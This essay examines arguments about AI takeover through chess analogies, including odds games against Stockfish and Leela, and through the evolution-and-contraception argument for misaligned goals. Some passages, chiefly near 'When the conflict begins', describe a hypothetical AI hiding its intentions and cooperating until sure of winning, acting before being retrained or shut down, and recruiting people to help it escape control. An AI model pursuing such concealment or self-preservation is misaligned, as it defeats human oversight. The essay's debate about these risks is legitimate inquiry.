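A speaker who says that a superintelligence would be to humans as Stockfish is to a chess player assumes that general ability has something like a scale, on which one mind can be far above another. Yudkowsky defended this assumption in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Its main character, Mr. Humman, is a small-town chess player who believes he belongs to the "top tier", where no one is better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman, Tessa,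 points out that he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance against a player rated 2400. This agrees with the Elo formula, in which a 40 percent score corresponds to a deficit of 70 points. Mr. Humman replies that a single number cannot capture his style, because players are good at different tactics. The Master beats him while editing an essay and playing two other people.

Tessa defends the ratings more carefully than her opponent attacks them. A rating works because results are mostly transitive. If Ann usually beats Bob, and Bob usually beats Carl, then Ann usually beats Carl. The formula makes this exact by multiplying odds, so if Ann's odds against Bob and Bob's odds against Carl are both three to one, Ann's odds against Carl should be nine to one. Tessa doesn't claim that a player's skill comes from a single mechanism in the head with one number attached. She imagines an arrow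 on every possible chess position, pointing to whichever of two players would tend to find the better move there. The arrows don't all agree, but if ninety percent of them point to the same player, one number predicts the results well.

Commenters below the story pointed out that Tessa assumes some moves are better than others, when a move might be good against cautious players and bad against aggressive ones. Styles could then beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) is about the same assumption. In one sense, moves do have an objective quality. Chess is finite, so with perfect play from both sides every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a move that turns a win into a draw is a mistake against any opponent.

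That kind of quality is not the same as strength, though, as another commenter showed with two imaginary programs that never make a move that worsens their theoretical result. The first picks the safe moves that people find hardest to answer, and it beats every human. The second offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn and steers towards positions where it is hard for its opponent to make a mistake. If perfect play leads to a draw, neither program can be beaten, but the second draws with beginners and might never reach a rating of 1000, which would put it thousands of points below the first.

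The first commenter cited *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, as evidence about real games. In the paper, a game is shaped like a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents skill, and stronger strategies beat weaker ones. Width represents the variety of styles at a given level that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and it shrinks towards the highest levels of skill. Style can decide a match between players of similar strength, but it seldom lets a much weaker player win. Mr. Humman's mistake is to think that style could decide a game between him and a Master because it can decide one between two Masters.

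General ability resembles chess skill in some ways. Few people would deny that they are more intelligent than a squirrel, and Tessa uses this comparison well. Any argument that no mind can be smarter than a human's because intelligence is complicated would also show that no human is smarter than a squirrel. She also notes that people who do well at chess usually do better than average at other mental tasks, so, as in chess, most comparisons agree on who is more able.

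People and machines have often been better at different tasks. A pocket calculator has long been better than any human at arithmetic and useless at everything else, so rating each with a single number would have predicted very little about which would win at a given task. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly every task, so the definition itself implies that a single scale can rank them. The factual question is then whether anyone will build a system that meets the definition.

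Even with a perfect scale of ability, we could not tell how often the stronger side would win, because that also depends on the game. The 400 in the Elo formula applies to chess, which has no dice or hidden cards. One commenter wondered how much more deluded Mr. Humman would have become if he had played a game with random elements and beaten the expert by luck. In such a game, the same difference in skill produces a smaller difference in results. A struggle over the real world would involve chance, hidden information and unequal resources, so an AI might be as far above humans as Stockfish is and still not be a hundred-to-one favourite.

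Several readers objected that no serious critic of Yudkowsky believes what Mr. Humman believes, and they are mostly right. The story refutes the view that nothing could be much smarter than a person. Some people do hold that view, but researchers argue about how fast AI systems will improve and what training does to their goals.

### Kasparov against the World

Humanity would play as a team rather than as one player. In 1999 Kasparov played an internet game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each of their team's moves, and he won after 62 moves. Hotz brought up this game in the 2023 debate and said the team would have won easily with more practice. He was arguing that a group can be far more capable than its members, and he already counted companies and governments as superintelligences. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans, with any amount of practice, could beat Stockfish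 15, the 2022 version of the chess engine.

Nobody has run that match, but Yudkowsky's prediction is reasonable. The crowd lasted 62 moves against the world champion, which most of its members could not have done alone, so pooling their judgment must have helped. Pooling would have to help far more to close a gap of 800 points. A vote can select a good move only if some voters have found it, and the moves needed against Stockfish may be ones that no human finds. Mr. Humman meets the same problem when he offers to partner with the Master and cover his weaknesses. Tessa explains that the Master would take longer to ask Mr. Humman a chess question than to answer it himself.

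The comparison is weaker outside chess. A voting crowd has to agree on one move at a time, but billions of people can work on different problems at once and build tools as they go, including other AI systems. Yudkowsky also had a reply to this. He compared people to planets and said that some AIs would be moons that could help them, but others would be suns working together against them, and no number of planets and moons adds up to a sun.

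Hotz did not accept that superintelligent AIs would work together. Writing the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), he was pleased that they had reached a disagreement evidence could settle, over whether such AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Hotz thought the AIs would betray each other, and Yudkowsky thought they would find a way not to. If Hotz is right, chess is a poor model because it has only two sides. People could still be ruined by a war among AIs that was not aimed at them, but being the weakest party would no longer guarantee that they lose.

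Another difference favours the humans, because a draw in chess is half a success, while for people facing a hostile AI, survival would be enough. The weaker side's small expected score against Stockfish comes almost entirely from draws.

### The fortress

Skeptics often point to silly mistakes by AI systems as proof that they could never outmanoeuvre people. Chess is a good test of that reasoning, because Stockfish makes silly mistakes too. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to get at Black, who can ignore White's rooks and shuffle the king back and forth for ever. A person who has just learned the game can see that this position, known as a fortress, is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as winning for White.

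The engine searches a long way ahead but judges the positions at the end of its search mainly by features such as extra material. It recognises the draw only when its search extends far enough for the fifty-move rule to apply. This rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The post describes a puzzle that its author and a friend spent hours on and decided was a draw for this reason. The engine marked their answer wrong, then changed its assessment as they played through the moves it recommended. Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine built around a neural network, does no better on these positions.

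This is a counterexample to something Yudkowsky implied about AlphaGo in the Future of Life Institute remarks, where he compared people who think they can spot its mistakes to people who think they can see profitable patterns in share prices with the naked eye. That may be a sound rule of thumb for Go professionals, but beginners can spot some of Stockfish's mistakes. The prediction argument still holds because it doesn't require perfect play. An engine only has to win the games it actually plays, and a blind spot doesn't matter if the opponent can't steer the game there.

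The engine's developers appear to have reasoned in much the same way. According to a commenter below the post, every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games against itself, and code for detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity because the positions are too rare. The commenter thought it would not be hard to make a slightly weaker version that evaluated fortresses correctly.

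The post concludes that an AI that beat humans at everything except one set of visual puzzles, a well-known weakness of AI systems at the time, could still be capable of taking over the world. That would depend on how often the weakness decided a real conflict, and on whether people could find it and force the AI into situations that exposed it. People know that Stockfish goes wrong in fortress positions, but they still lose to it because it beats them before they can set one up.

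## Chess with pieces removed: how much skill outweighs resources

Skeptics object that the chess comparison leaves out humanity's main advantage. A normal game of chess starts with equal armies, but in a conflict with a newly built AI, people would start with nearly all the weapons, factories, power stations and computers. Chess players can measure what such an advantage is worth through odds games, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing to give a weaker opponent a fair chance.

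In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with pieces removed. He was responding to the AI safety video maker Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles saw no point in discussing the details of the fight, because the amateur could not expect to win. titotal is an amateur, with an estimated rating of 1100 compared with Stockfish's 3549. At equal material, he would score about one point in 1.3 million games under the Elo formula.

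### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal set up the positions on Lichess, a free chess website, and played the site's strongest version of Stockfish, which had one second of calculation per move. The table shows his results, with the pieces counted in the usual way: a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine.

| Stockfish starts without | Points, titotal to Stockfish | Result for titotal | His equivalent rating | By the Elo formula |
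|---|---|---|---|---|
| a queen | 39 to 30 | 9 wins in 10 games | 3900 | 3930 |
| two bishops | 39 to 33 | 2 wins in 4 games | 3549 | 3549 |
| a rook | 39 to 34 | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games | 2750 | 2870 |

He won his first three games with an extra queen, and lost only once, when he blundered the queen away. With an extra rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before he drew one, and played about 30 more before he won. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, it beat him every time.

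A rook counts for only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. titotal therefore played the opening on roughly equal terms, and Stockfish had usually won back much of his lead before the rook could do anything. In one game he was still three points ahead when he saw that a knight was about to attack his king and rook together, so he moved the rook to a square where a bishop could attack them both.

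An equivalent rating is the rating of a player who would get the same score against Stockfish from the normal starting position. For a score of *s*, the Elo formula puts that player 400 × log₁₀((1 − *s*)/*s*) points below Stockfish. A 2 percent score means a gap of 676 points, which gives a rating of about 2870. titotal's figure of 2750 corresponds to a score of only 1 percent, so he understated his result. With an extra rook, he did about as well as the formula predicts Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, would do with no extra pieces.

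These are small samples. A player with a 70 percent chance of winning each game would still win at least nine out of ten about 15 percent of the time, and four games with two bishops are too few to show much. But a player with a one-in-a-million chance in each game would not win nine out of ten by luck, so the queen clearly made the difference.

### Why trading helps the side that is ahead

titotal's plan was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces whenever he could. An even trade leaves the difference in points unchanged but makes the ratio larger. He started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 percent. If each side loses its knights and bishops, worth 12 points in all, he has 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent. If the rooks go too, he has 17 against 8, more than twice as much.

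Trading also makes the game simpler. It takes pieces to trap pieces, as titotal puts it, so each exchange leaves the stronger player with fewer ways to set problems for the opponent. The side that is behind should avoid trades. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several chess engines, argues in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

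A weak player may not be able to carry out this plan. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, says that when he was rated about 2400 he could give students an extra knight and break even with players rated about 1800, so the knight made up for 600 points. Between players rated 1100 and 900 it makes up for about 200 points, and between average eight-year-olds perhaps 50, because both sides keep losing pieces by accident. For the same reason, when titotal was a child, his father could beat him while playing without a queen.

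### A grandmaster with an extra knight

A grandmaster needs much less than an extra queen to beat an engine. In April 2020 David Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster, played six games against Komodo, an engine Kaufman had helped to develop. Komodo started each game without a knight, and each player had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. Smerdon won 5–1. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that this was the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster accepted an extra knight at this speed from any opponent.

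In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon estimated that Komodo was 900 rating points stronger than he was, enough to score more than 99 points in 100 games at equal material. In the first game he quickly blundered away his extra piece and lost. After that he stopped looking for the objectively best moves and simplified the position wherever he could. He gave up a pawn to exchange queens in the second game and a good bishop to do the same in the third. On the second day he chose an opening that locks the pawns together and leaves little room for tactics. One of these wins still took 103 moves.

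About three-quarters of the people who made predictions, including many grandmasters, had expected the engine to win. Hardly anyone predicted a close match. Smerdon suspected that people focused on one advantage, either skill or material, and made a confident prediction from that alone. Much the same happens in debates about AI, where one speaker cites the gap in intelligence, another cites the gap in resources, and neither has a way to compare the two.

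### Engines that learned to play from behind

Stockfish's developers didn't design it for odds games. By Kaufman's figures, a human master giving an extra rook would probably have beaten titotal about as often as Stockfish did. This suggests that the engine's extra thousand points of strength helped it little when it was behind.

An ordinary engine looks for moves that hold up against the best replies. When it is a queen down, no such move exists, so its best chance is a move that a real opponent will probably answer wrongly. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this problem in Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine. Starting without its queen against a fixed opponent, Leela won 23 percent of its games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35 percent with 800, but only 25 percent with 20,000. Leela stopped setting traps because the longer search found the correct reply to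 each one.

Joshi solved this by making the engine keep underestimating its opponent. The search examines each of the opponent's possible replies a number of times, and normally shifts towards whichever proves best. In his version, each reply's share of the total stays fixed once that total reaches a set limit. Suppose the limit is 40, and the search has examined a natural reply that falls into a trap 30 times and the reply that avoids it 10 times. From then on, the engine treats the opponent as 75 percent likely to fall into the trap, even if a deeper search shows that the other reply is much better. With this change, Leela's score rose at every step, to 37, 58 and 82 percent. Against people online, the bots gained about 150 rating points.

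Volunteers had also trained special networks for odds games. Kaufman and another contributor describe the training in his *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Each network starts with a piece missing and plays 100,000 to 500,000 games against another network that imitates human players. The two never change sides, so the first network learns strong play for one side and human play for the other. This lets the search look for moves that people tend to miss. The bots run on Kaufman's home computers.

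*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that playing the Leela odds bots "feels like playing chess while tired". The bots avoid exchanges even when this makes their position objectively worse. A post on Lichess explains the risk using rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats someone who always throws rock, but a player who always throws paper will lose to scissors.

The results reversed Smerdon's. In 2024 a version of Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses, at the same speed as the Smerdon match. Marcogio9 (2024) notes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that a newer version of Komodo had won only three games, drawn eight and lost ten in three such matches. In 2025 Kaufman reported that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, had lost to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

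Below the report on Nakamura, forum member Pablo Restrepo, rated 2082 on Lichess, posted three games he had drawn against the rook-odds bot. He had locked the pawns together and shuffled his king back and forth until the position repeated. This method kept him from losing but gave him almost no chance of winning, which was what Nakamura had been trying to do.

### What the handicaps are worth now

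A break-even rating is the rating at which a human would score half the points against the bot. Kaufman has published estimates of this rating for several handicaps in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move. FIDE (International Chess Federation) ratings tend to be lower than Lichess ratings.

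| Leela starts without | Human's time | Break-even rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a queen | 3 min + 2 s | 2767 Lichess (2607 if Leela plays Black) | survey of games, March and April 2025 |
| a queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 2860 Lichess, or 2582 FIDE blitz | over 400 games by masters, 2026 |
| a rook | 3 min + 2 s | 2909 | 59 games against top-50 grandmasters, 2025 |
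| a rook | 90 min + 30 s | about 2400 FIDE | 31 games, November 2025 |
| a knight | 90 min + 30 s | about 2600 FIDE | Kaufman's judgment, from very few games |
| two knights | 90 min + 30 s | about 2000 FIDE | Kaufman's judgment, from five games |

The 31 long games come from an event in Jerusalem with prize money and precautions against cheating. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five against opponents whose ratings averaged 2166. That is a performance rating of 2321, though chance alone could have moved it by a hundred points or more either way. Kaufman settled on a higher figure, partly because Leela did better against the titled players and partly because he thought many of the others were young and underrated. No player beat Leela with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97 percent, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent.

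Leela's results depend heavily on the time limit, because Leela always plays quickly and a longer game mainly gives the human more time to think. At rook odds, Leela's performance was about 600 points lower in the long games than in the three-minute ones. Early in 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reported that Leela had won 178 games, drawn two and lost none at knight odds against humans who had only one minute for the game plus one second per move.

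The 2026 challenge offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's leading grandmasters at fast chess, succeeded, winning 20–14 after a losing first day. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would generally allow a repetition when it was far behind, but draws didn't help them win the prize. The rating system counts a draw as half a loss, so break-even ratings understate how well the humans did at avoiding defeat.

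Figures from casual games need more caution. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts Lichess games by handicap, speed and the human's rating, for 14 handicaps ranging from two knights to a queen and both rooks. Many of the groups contain few games, and one spike in the graphs came from a single user who had played more than a thousand. Its author suspects that the data overstate Leela's strength, because players who start winning stop or move on to a harder setting, while those who keep losing stay interested. Some players also move as fast as Leela does, and one reader admitted to resigning early because the games didn't count. When the author later estimated break-even ratings from the data, they seemed a couple of hundred points too high.

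Even so, the bots limit what we can conclude from titotal's experiment. In early 2024, the first queen-odds bot performed at about 1800 on Lichess, in games played at roughly the same speed as those in which titotal was rated 1600. By the Elo formula, he would score about 24 percent against it, compared with the 90 percent he scored against Stockfish. Later versions of the bot are much stronger.

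With an extra knight and time to think, the best humans can probably still beat Leela. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster, narrowly won a long-game match at knight odds in January 2025. Blass wrote that October, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat top humans?*, that Leela would lose such a match to the world's best players. He also expected people to learn from each match and do better in the next. Kaufman's estimate of 2600 is compatible with this, since a player rated 2850 would expect to score about 81 percent against an opponent rated 2600. Blass reported that Kaufman's team hopes to beat top players in long games even without a rook, but he doubted that an engine could ever do it without a knight.

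### What carries over to AI

titotal didn't claim to know what would correspond to a queen in a war with an AI. He thought it would have to be far more than 30 percent more people, because generals have often beaten larger armies. His point was that nobody can infer victory from superior intelligence alone, since the same inference would have told him that he could not beat Stockfish with an extra queen.

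Some handicap will always be too large, even for Leela. One reader of the LeelaPieceOdds post, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat the bot on about the tenth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. But Leela does show how easily people can misjudge the advantage they need. An extra queen was plenty against one superhuman engine but not nearly enough against another that had learned to exploit human mistakes. Skeptics who feel safe because humanity has more resources are making a similar estimate about an opponent nobody has faced.

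Chess also leaves out much that would help the more intelligent side. titotal mentions secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology, and defections and betrayal. An AI might persuade or pay people to help it, whereas a chess player can't win over the opponent's pieces. Its resources could also grow, partly because people would give it more. The LeelaPieceOdds post predicts that when an AI fails at the work its developers want, they will keep making it cleverer and giving it more tools, even as it looks more capable of escaping their control.

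Speed would matter too. If an AI thinks thousands of times faster than people, as MIRI expects, then humanity is playing something closer to a one-minute chess game than a long one, and extra pieces are much less useful in such short games. But war also requires physical work, such as building factories, which can't be done as fast as thinking.

Other differences favor humans. An AI that people discovered early would still depend on them for electricity and hardware, and it might face all the world's armed forces at once. titotal points out that intelligence would be of little help against a missile already heading for the AI's servers. He adds that a less intelligent AI that people can control might help them defeat it.

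Leela also had a lot of practice. It learned what people overlook by playing hundreds of thousands of games in which losing had no consequences. An AI planning to seize power would have few chances to rehearse, and if its first attempt failed, people might catch it and take precautions. Humans would lose the benefit of practice too. Smerdon and Xiong both started badly and improved, but people might not get a second chance in a war with a superintelligence.

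One of titotal's readers offered strategy video games as a rival comparison. At high difficulty levels, these games often give the computer's side large extra resources, and good human players still beat it. This fits Kaufman's observation that an extra piece is worth little to someone who plays badly. Smerdon could win with an extra knight because he had spent much of his life learning to use one. Humanity has never practised using its resources against a superintelligence, and its governments would first have to agree on what to do.

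A test in which an AI breaks into a simulated computer network that nobody is defending doesn't measure how the AI would do against opponents who fight back.

### When the conflict begins

In chess, both players know that a game is under way and can see every piece. titotal's case for humanity assumes something similar, because the resource advantage he describes is greatest if people discover a rogue AI early. One of his readers replied that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. A capable AI would hide the conflict while it was weak and cooperate until it had made sure of winning. By then, humans might no longer have the resource advantage.

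This is a serious objection, since nothing obliges an AI to start the game without its queen. But it assumes that the AI can already hide its intentions well when it first has a reason to. If AI systems improve gradually, some may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Catching them would warn people about later systems, although people might not act on the warning.

Waiting could also be risky for the AI. Developers regularly retrain and replace their systems, so while the AI waits, they may change its goals or switch it off in favor of a newer model. If it expected this, it might have to act while people still had most of the resources.

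## Contraception and ice cream: what the evolution argument claims

Nobody writes a goal into a neural network as programmers did for Stockfish, so speakers who expect an AI's goals to differ from human ones need some other evidence. They most often turn to the history of their own species, in an argument with four steps:

1. Natural selection favored genes that spread, whether through their carriers' own offspring or through relatives.
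2. Selection built animals that pursued stand-ins for this, such as sex and sweetness.
3. One of these animals became clever enough to change its surroundings.
4. The stand-ins came apart from the spreading of genes, as with contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

Relatives matter in the first step because they carry copies of the same genes. On average, a brother shares half of a person's genes and a first cousin shares an eighth. Yudkowsky repeated a joke based on this arithmetic on Bankless, in which two brothers or eight cousins count for as much as oneself.

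In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares points out that apes could not have eaten or mated for the sake of their genes, because they could not reason about genes. Humans can, but they still eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it. Soares adds that they would fight anyone who tried to replace their pleasure in good food with calculations about fitness. The human case suggests that a superintelligence might work out what its makers meant and still not care, which matters because optimists sometimes say that it would be clever enough to work this out.

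### Two claims that debaters merge

Contraception and ice cream usually come up together, but they support different conclusions. Contraception shows that a drive can persist while its original effect weakens. People want sex as much as ever, but it leads to children less often. Ice cream shows that someone who knew only the selection pressure could not have predicted which food people would love.

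A drive can predictably lose its old effect. An observer who knew that apes enjoyed sex and that raising a child took years of work could have guessed that clever apes would look for a way to have sex without having children. Soares himself calls the outcome predictable. A new pleasure can also be surprising but harmless. AI Frontiers mentions music and rollercoasters, which nobody could have deduced from natural selection, but neither keeps many people from having children.

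The argument for doom needs both claims. If engineers could foresee how an AI's drives would go wrong, they could try to train against it. If they couldn't foresee what an AI would come to like, but what it liked still left room for people, the result would be surprising but not catastrophic.

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the day it came out, and his summary of its argument doesn't separate the two. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) lists ice cream, sucralose, sex with contraception and the peacock's tail as things that would have been hard to predict. The tail is an example of surprise only. It makes a peacock easier for predators to catch, but peahens prefer it, so males with fine tails leave more offspring, which is the effect that selection favored.

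### How the versions differ

On Bankless, Yudkowsky used ice cream as an example of excess, describing it as richer than anything in the ancestral environment. This isn't quite right, because early humans had both honey and animal fat. Honey is roughly four-fifths sugar, so a mixture of equal weights of honey and fat is about half fat and two-fifths sugar, much more of each than ice cream contains.

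The book makes this difficulty the argument. *And it was surprisingly good* describes the passage, in which aliens study human evolution and learn that human taste buds respond to fat, sugar and salt. The aliens could predict that people would want something fatty, sweet and salty, but bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does. The book uses the ice cream example to make a point about prediction, whereas the podcast used it to make one about excess.

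When Soares promoted the book on Clearer Thinking, he used Oreos and Doritos to illustrate the same point as the contraception example, that new technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a big one.

Soares's earlier blog post makes a bolder claim, predicting a "sharp left turn" at which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it trained in, while the good behaviour its makers instilled does not carry over. He reasons that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, but nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what its makers want. His main illustration is evolution, which he calls "the one real example of intelligence being developed". He admits that he is summarising his view instead of arguing for it, and that engineers who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural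 selection had.

Chapter 4 of the book puts more weight on how indirectly selection works. According to AI Frontiers, a taste for sugar spread among prehistoric people, rather than a desire for energy. Similarly, an AI that had learned to seek human approval might drug people to make them express happiness. The book then gives further reasons to think that developers would miss such problems, including that some would appear only after an AI had reflected on itself or built other AIs. The step from "training has odd results" to "everyone dies" depends on these reasons, which a listener who hears only the contraception example would miss.

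On the podcast, Yudkowsky's claim became stronger within a few minutes. He first said that no law guarantees that selecting hard for one simple thing will produce a mind that wants that thing, which a single counterexample is enough to establish. When David Hoffman asked about the parallel with AI, Yudkowsky called this kind of mismatch "the obvious thing to expect to happen with AI, because why wouldn't it?" That is a claim about what is likely, and he supported it by asking the other side for a reason to doubt it.

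### Testing the bear fat

*And it was surprisingly good* tests an assumption in the book's example, that bear fat with honey and salt is unappealing. The blogger bought a jar of rendered bear fat from a company in Vermont and served it to about ten people at a writing retreat. Six of them scored the snack and ice cream out of ten in a survey. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5.

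The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, so they were hardly typical, and they compared it with ice cream from memory. Even so, the result suggests that the aliens' guess about what people would enjoy was reasonable, though they were wrong about what people would mass-produce. One commenter thought they could have avoided this mistake too, because cattle are easier to farm than bears, sugar cane yields more sweetness than bees do, and people can digest a bowl of cream more easily than a bowl of pure fat. Others replied that such explanations are easy to come up with when you already know the answer. One asked the commenter to predict some other product of evolution without knowing it in advance.

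How predictable ice cream was therefore depends on how much the observer knew and how exact the prediction had to be. The observer could have predicted "something rich and sweet" but not "chocolate ice cream." Similarly, a developer would only need to know whether an AI's favorite thing was compatible with human survival, not exactly what it was. We can't tell from the ice cream example whether that would be easy or hard to predict.

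### Did evolution fail?

Some critics deny that humans are an example of failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that the final outcome is what counts, and that humans have done extraordinarily well by any reasonable measure of reproductive success. He puts them more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. Population estimates support this. The United Nations estimated the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2024, and estimates for wild chimpanzees range from about 170,000 to 300,000, so there are at least 27,000 people for every wild chimpanzee.

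Cannell adds that if high intelligence usually ruined a species' reproduction, we might expect to find the remains of civilisations built by earlier intelligent species, such as dinosaurs or elephants, before their reproduction failed. We have found none, but no other species seems to have become intelligent enough to build a civilisation. We can therefore learn little from the lack of remains about how often such a species would keep reproducing successfully.

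A commenter called TekhneMakre objected that Cannell was using the wrong measure, and the two continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Selection among genes favors those that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. The two measures can diverge widely, as in a textbook example that the writer Kaj Sotala uses in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Two types of organism start with ten individuals each. Individuals of one type leave three offspring each, and those of the other leave four. After seven generations, the slower type has grown from ten to 21,870, but its share has fallen from 50 percent to 12. It has succeeded by Cannell's measure but lost by TekhneMakre's.

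TekhneMakre also described a gene that helps its carriers breed slightly more, but each copy makes the whole species breed slightly less. Such a gene would spread to every member, even if the species then died out. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups, which limits such genes. He added that the choice of measure hardly mattered unless someone was willing to call humanity an evolutionary failure.

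Birth rates complicate Cannell's argument. The UN estimated in 2024 that the world average was about 2.25 births per woman, slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable in the long run, and that more than half of all countries were below 2.1. A commenter on Cannell's post expected groups with more children to replace those with fewer. Another replied that cultures change much faster than genes, so the groups with many children may also start having fewer. The UN expects the population to keep growing until the 2080s, to about 10.3 billion, so human numbers will look like a success for decades, even though people with the most freedom to choose their family size often have few children.

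Small families alone don't prove that people have stopped trying to spread their genes, since two well-supported children might produce more grandchildren than five neglected ones. Soares tests the motive in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* by asking readers if they would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would gladly accept. He also asks if parents would stop loving children who had moved from bodies to computers and no longer had any genes. Cannell pointed out that a few men do try very hard to father children through sperm donation, and some commit serious crimes in the process. TekhneMakre accepted some of these as real examples, but noted that few men show any interest in donating.

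Cannell is right about the results so far, and Soares is right about people's motives. In the one case we have, a mismatch in motives went along with enormous success for the genes. Someone who wants to know if AI will kill everyone has reason to care more about results, so Cannell's point is a serious challenge. TekhneMakre answered that the genes' success is a by-product. People developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, which increased their numbers, but the effect may not last once people can get what they want without having children. Cannell thought it circular to use predicted failures as evidence. Falling birth rates have at least been observed, but over too few generations to settle the matter.

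Cannell compares humanity as a whole with a large population of AI systems, in which the failures of some matter little. He acknowledges that the comparison would no longer hold, and doom would be more likely, if a single AI suddenly took over the world.

### Did evolution have a goal?

Talk of success and failure suggests that evolution was aiming at something. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had dropped that idea and decided that evolution has no utility function, meaning no fixed measure of success that it plans to raise. Sotala argues that biologists use fitness to measure how strongly selection favors a trait, and that treating it as the target is a mistake.

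He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. Each moth has two copies of a color gene. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one pale and one dark, and 16 have two dark, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder breeds all of the palest moths, three-quarters of the mixed ones and half of the darkest. If each of these 80 moths passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing by the starting numbers gives a fitness of 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark. The breeder wanted pale moths and may never have heard of fitness, and the two figures only measure how strongly the breeder favored each version. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that each can measure the intensity of selection.

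In nature, the favored trait keeps changing. Factory soot gave dark moths the advantage in English cities, and pale moths regained it when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that human ancestors had no single target to miss. Selection gave them a mixture of desires, including the desire to have and care for children, which most people still have. In a 2022 study he cites, 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

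He also denies that contraception broke an old link between sex and family size. Foragers limited their families long before it, often by infanticide. Two researchers recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Sotala thinks people have always weighed children against other things. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI would keep the goals its makers selected for, particularly if they selected for the same thing throughout.

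A commenter called leogao accepted most of these facts but not the conclusion. Moths turned whichever color, dark or pale, helped them survive and reproduce, so it is fair to say that selection favored survival and reproduction all along. The argument is that the same desires have different consequences in new surroundings, which does not require the old desires to disappear.

In reply, Sotala distinguished a weak version of the argument from a strong one. He accepted the weak version, that a drive created by some process may stop serving its original function when circumstances change. But he rejected the strong version, that human history gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become practically unrecognisable. leogao answered that the argument needed only the weak version. But a forecast of extinction depends on how far behaviour will drift, and the weak version gives no estimate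 of that.

The weak version of the argument doesn't require evolution to want anything, and Soares concedes that it cannot. But unlike evolution, AI developers have goals and can check whether they are achieving them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made this objection, pointing out that evolution was never trying to stop people from using birth control. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agreed, but argued that foresight has limits. Just as selection could not shape our ancestors' reactions to condoms before condoms existed, developers may be unable to prepare an AI for technologies that nobody has invented.

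### Sucralose as a repair

Sucralose seems to combine both claims, since it was hard to foresee and it satisfies a taste for energy without supplying any. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science and national security, questions the second claim. The reviewer argues that if selection favored anything, it was reproduction, and sugar mattered only as a means to that. In rich countries, the taste for sugar now makes many people obese, which harms their health and fertility. The reviewer therefore sees sucralose as a "patch" that brings people closer to evolution's supposed aim, since eating it doesn't lead people to starve or forget to have children.

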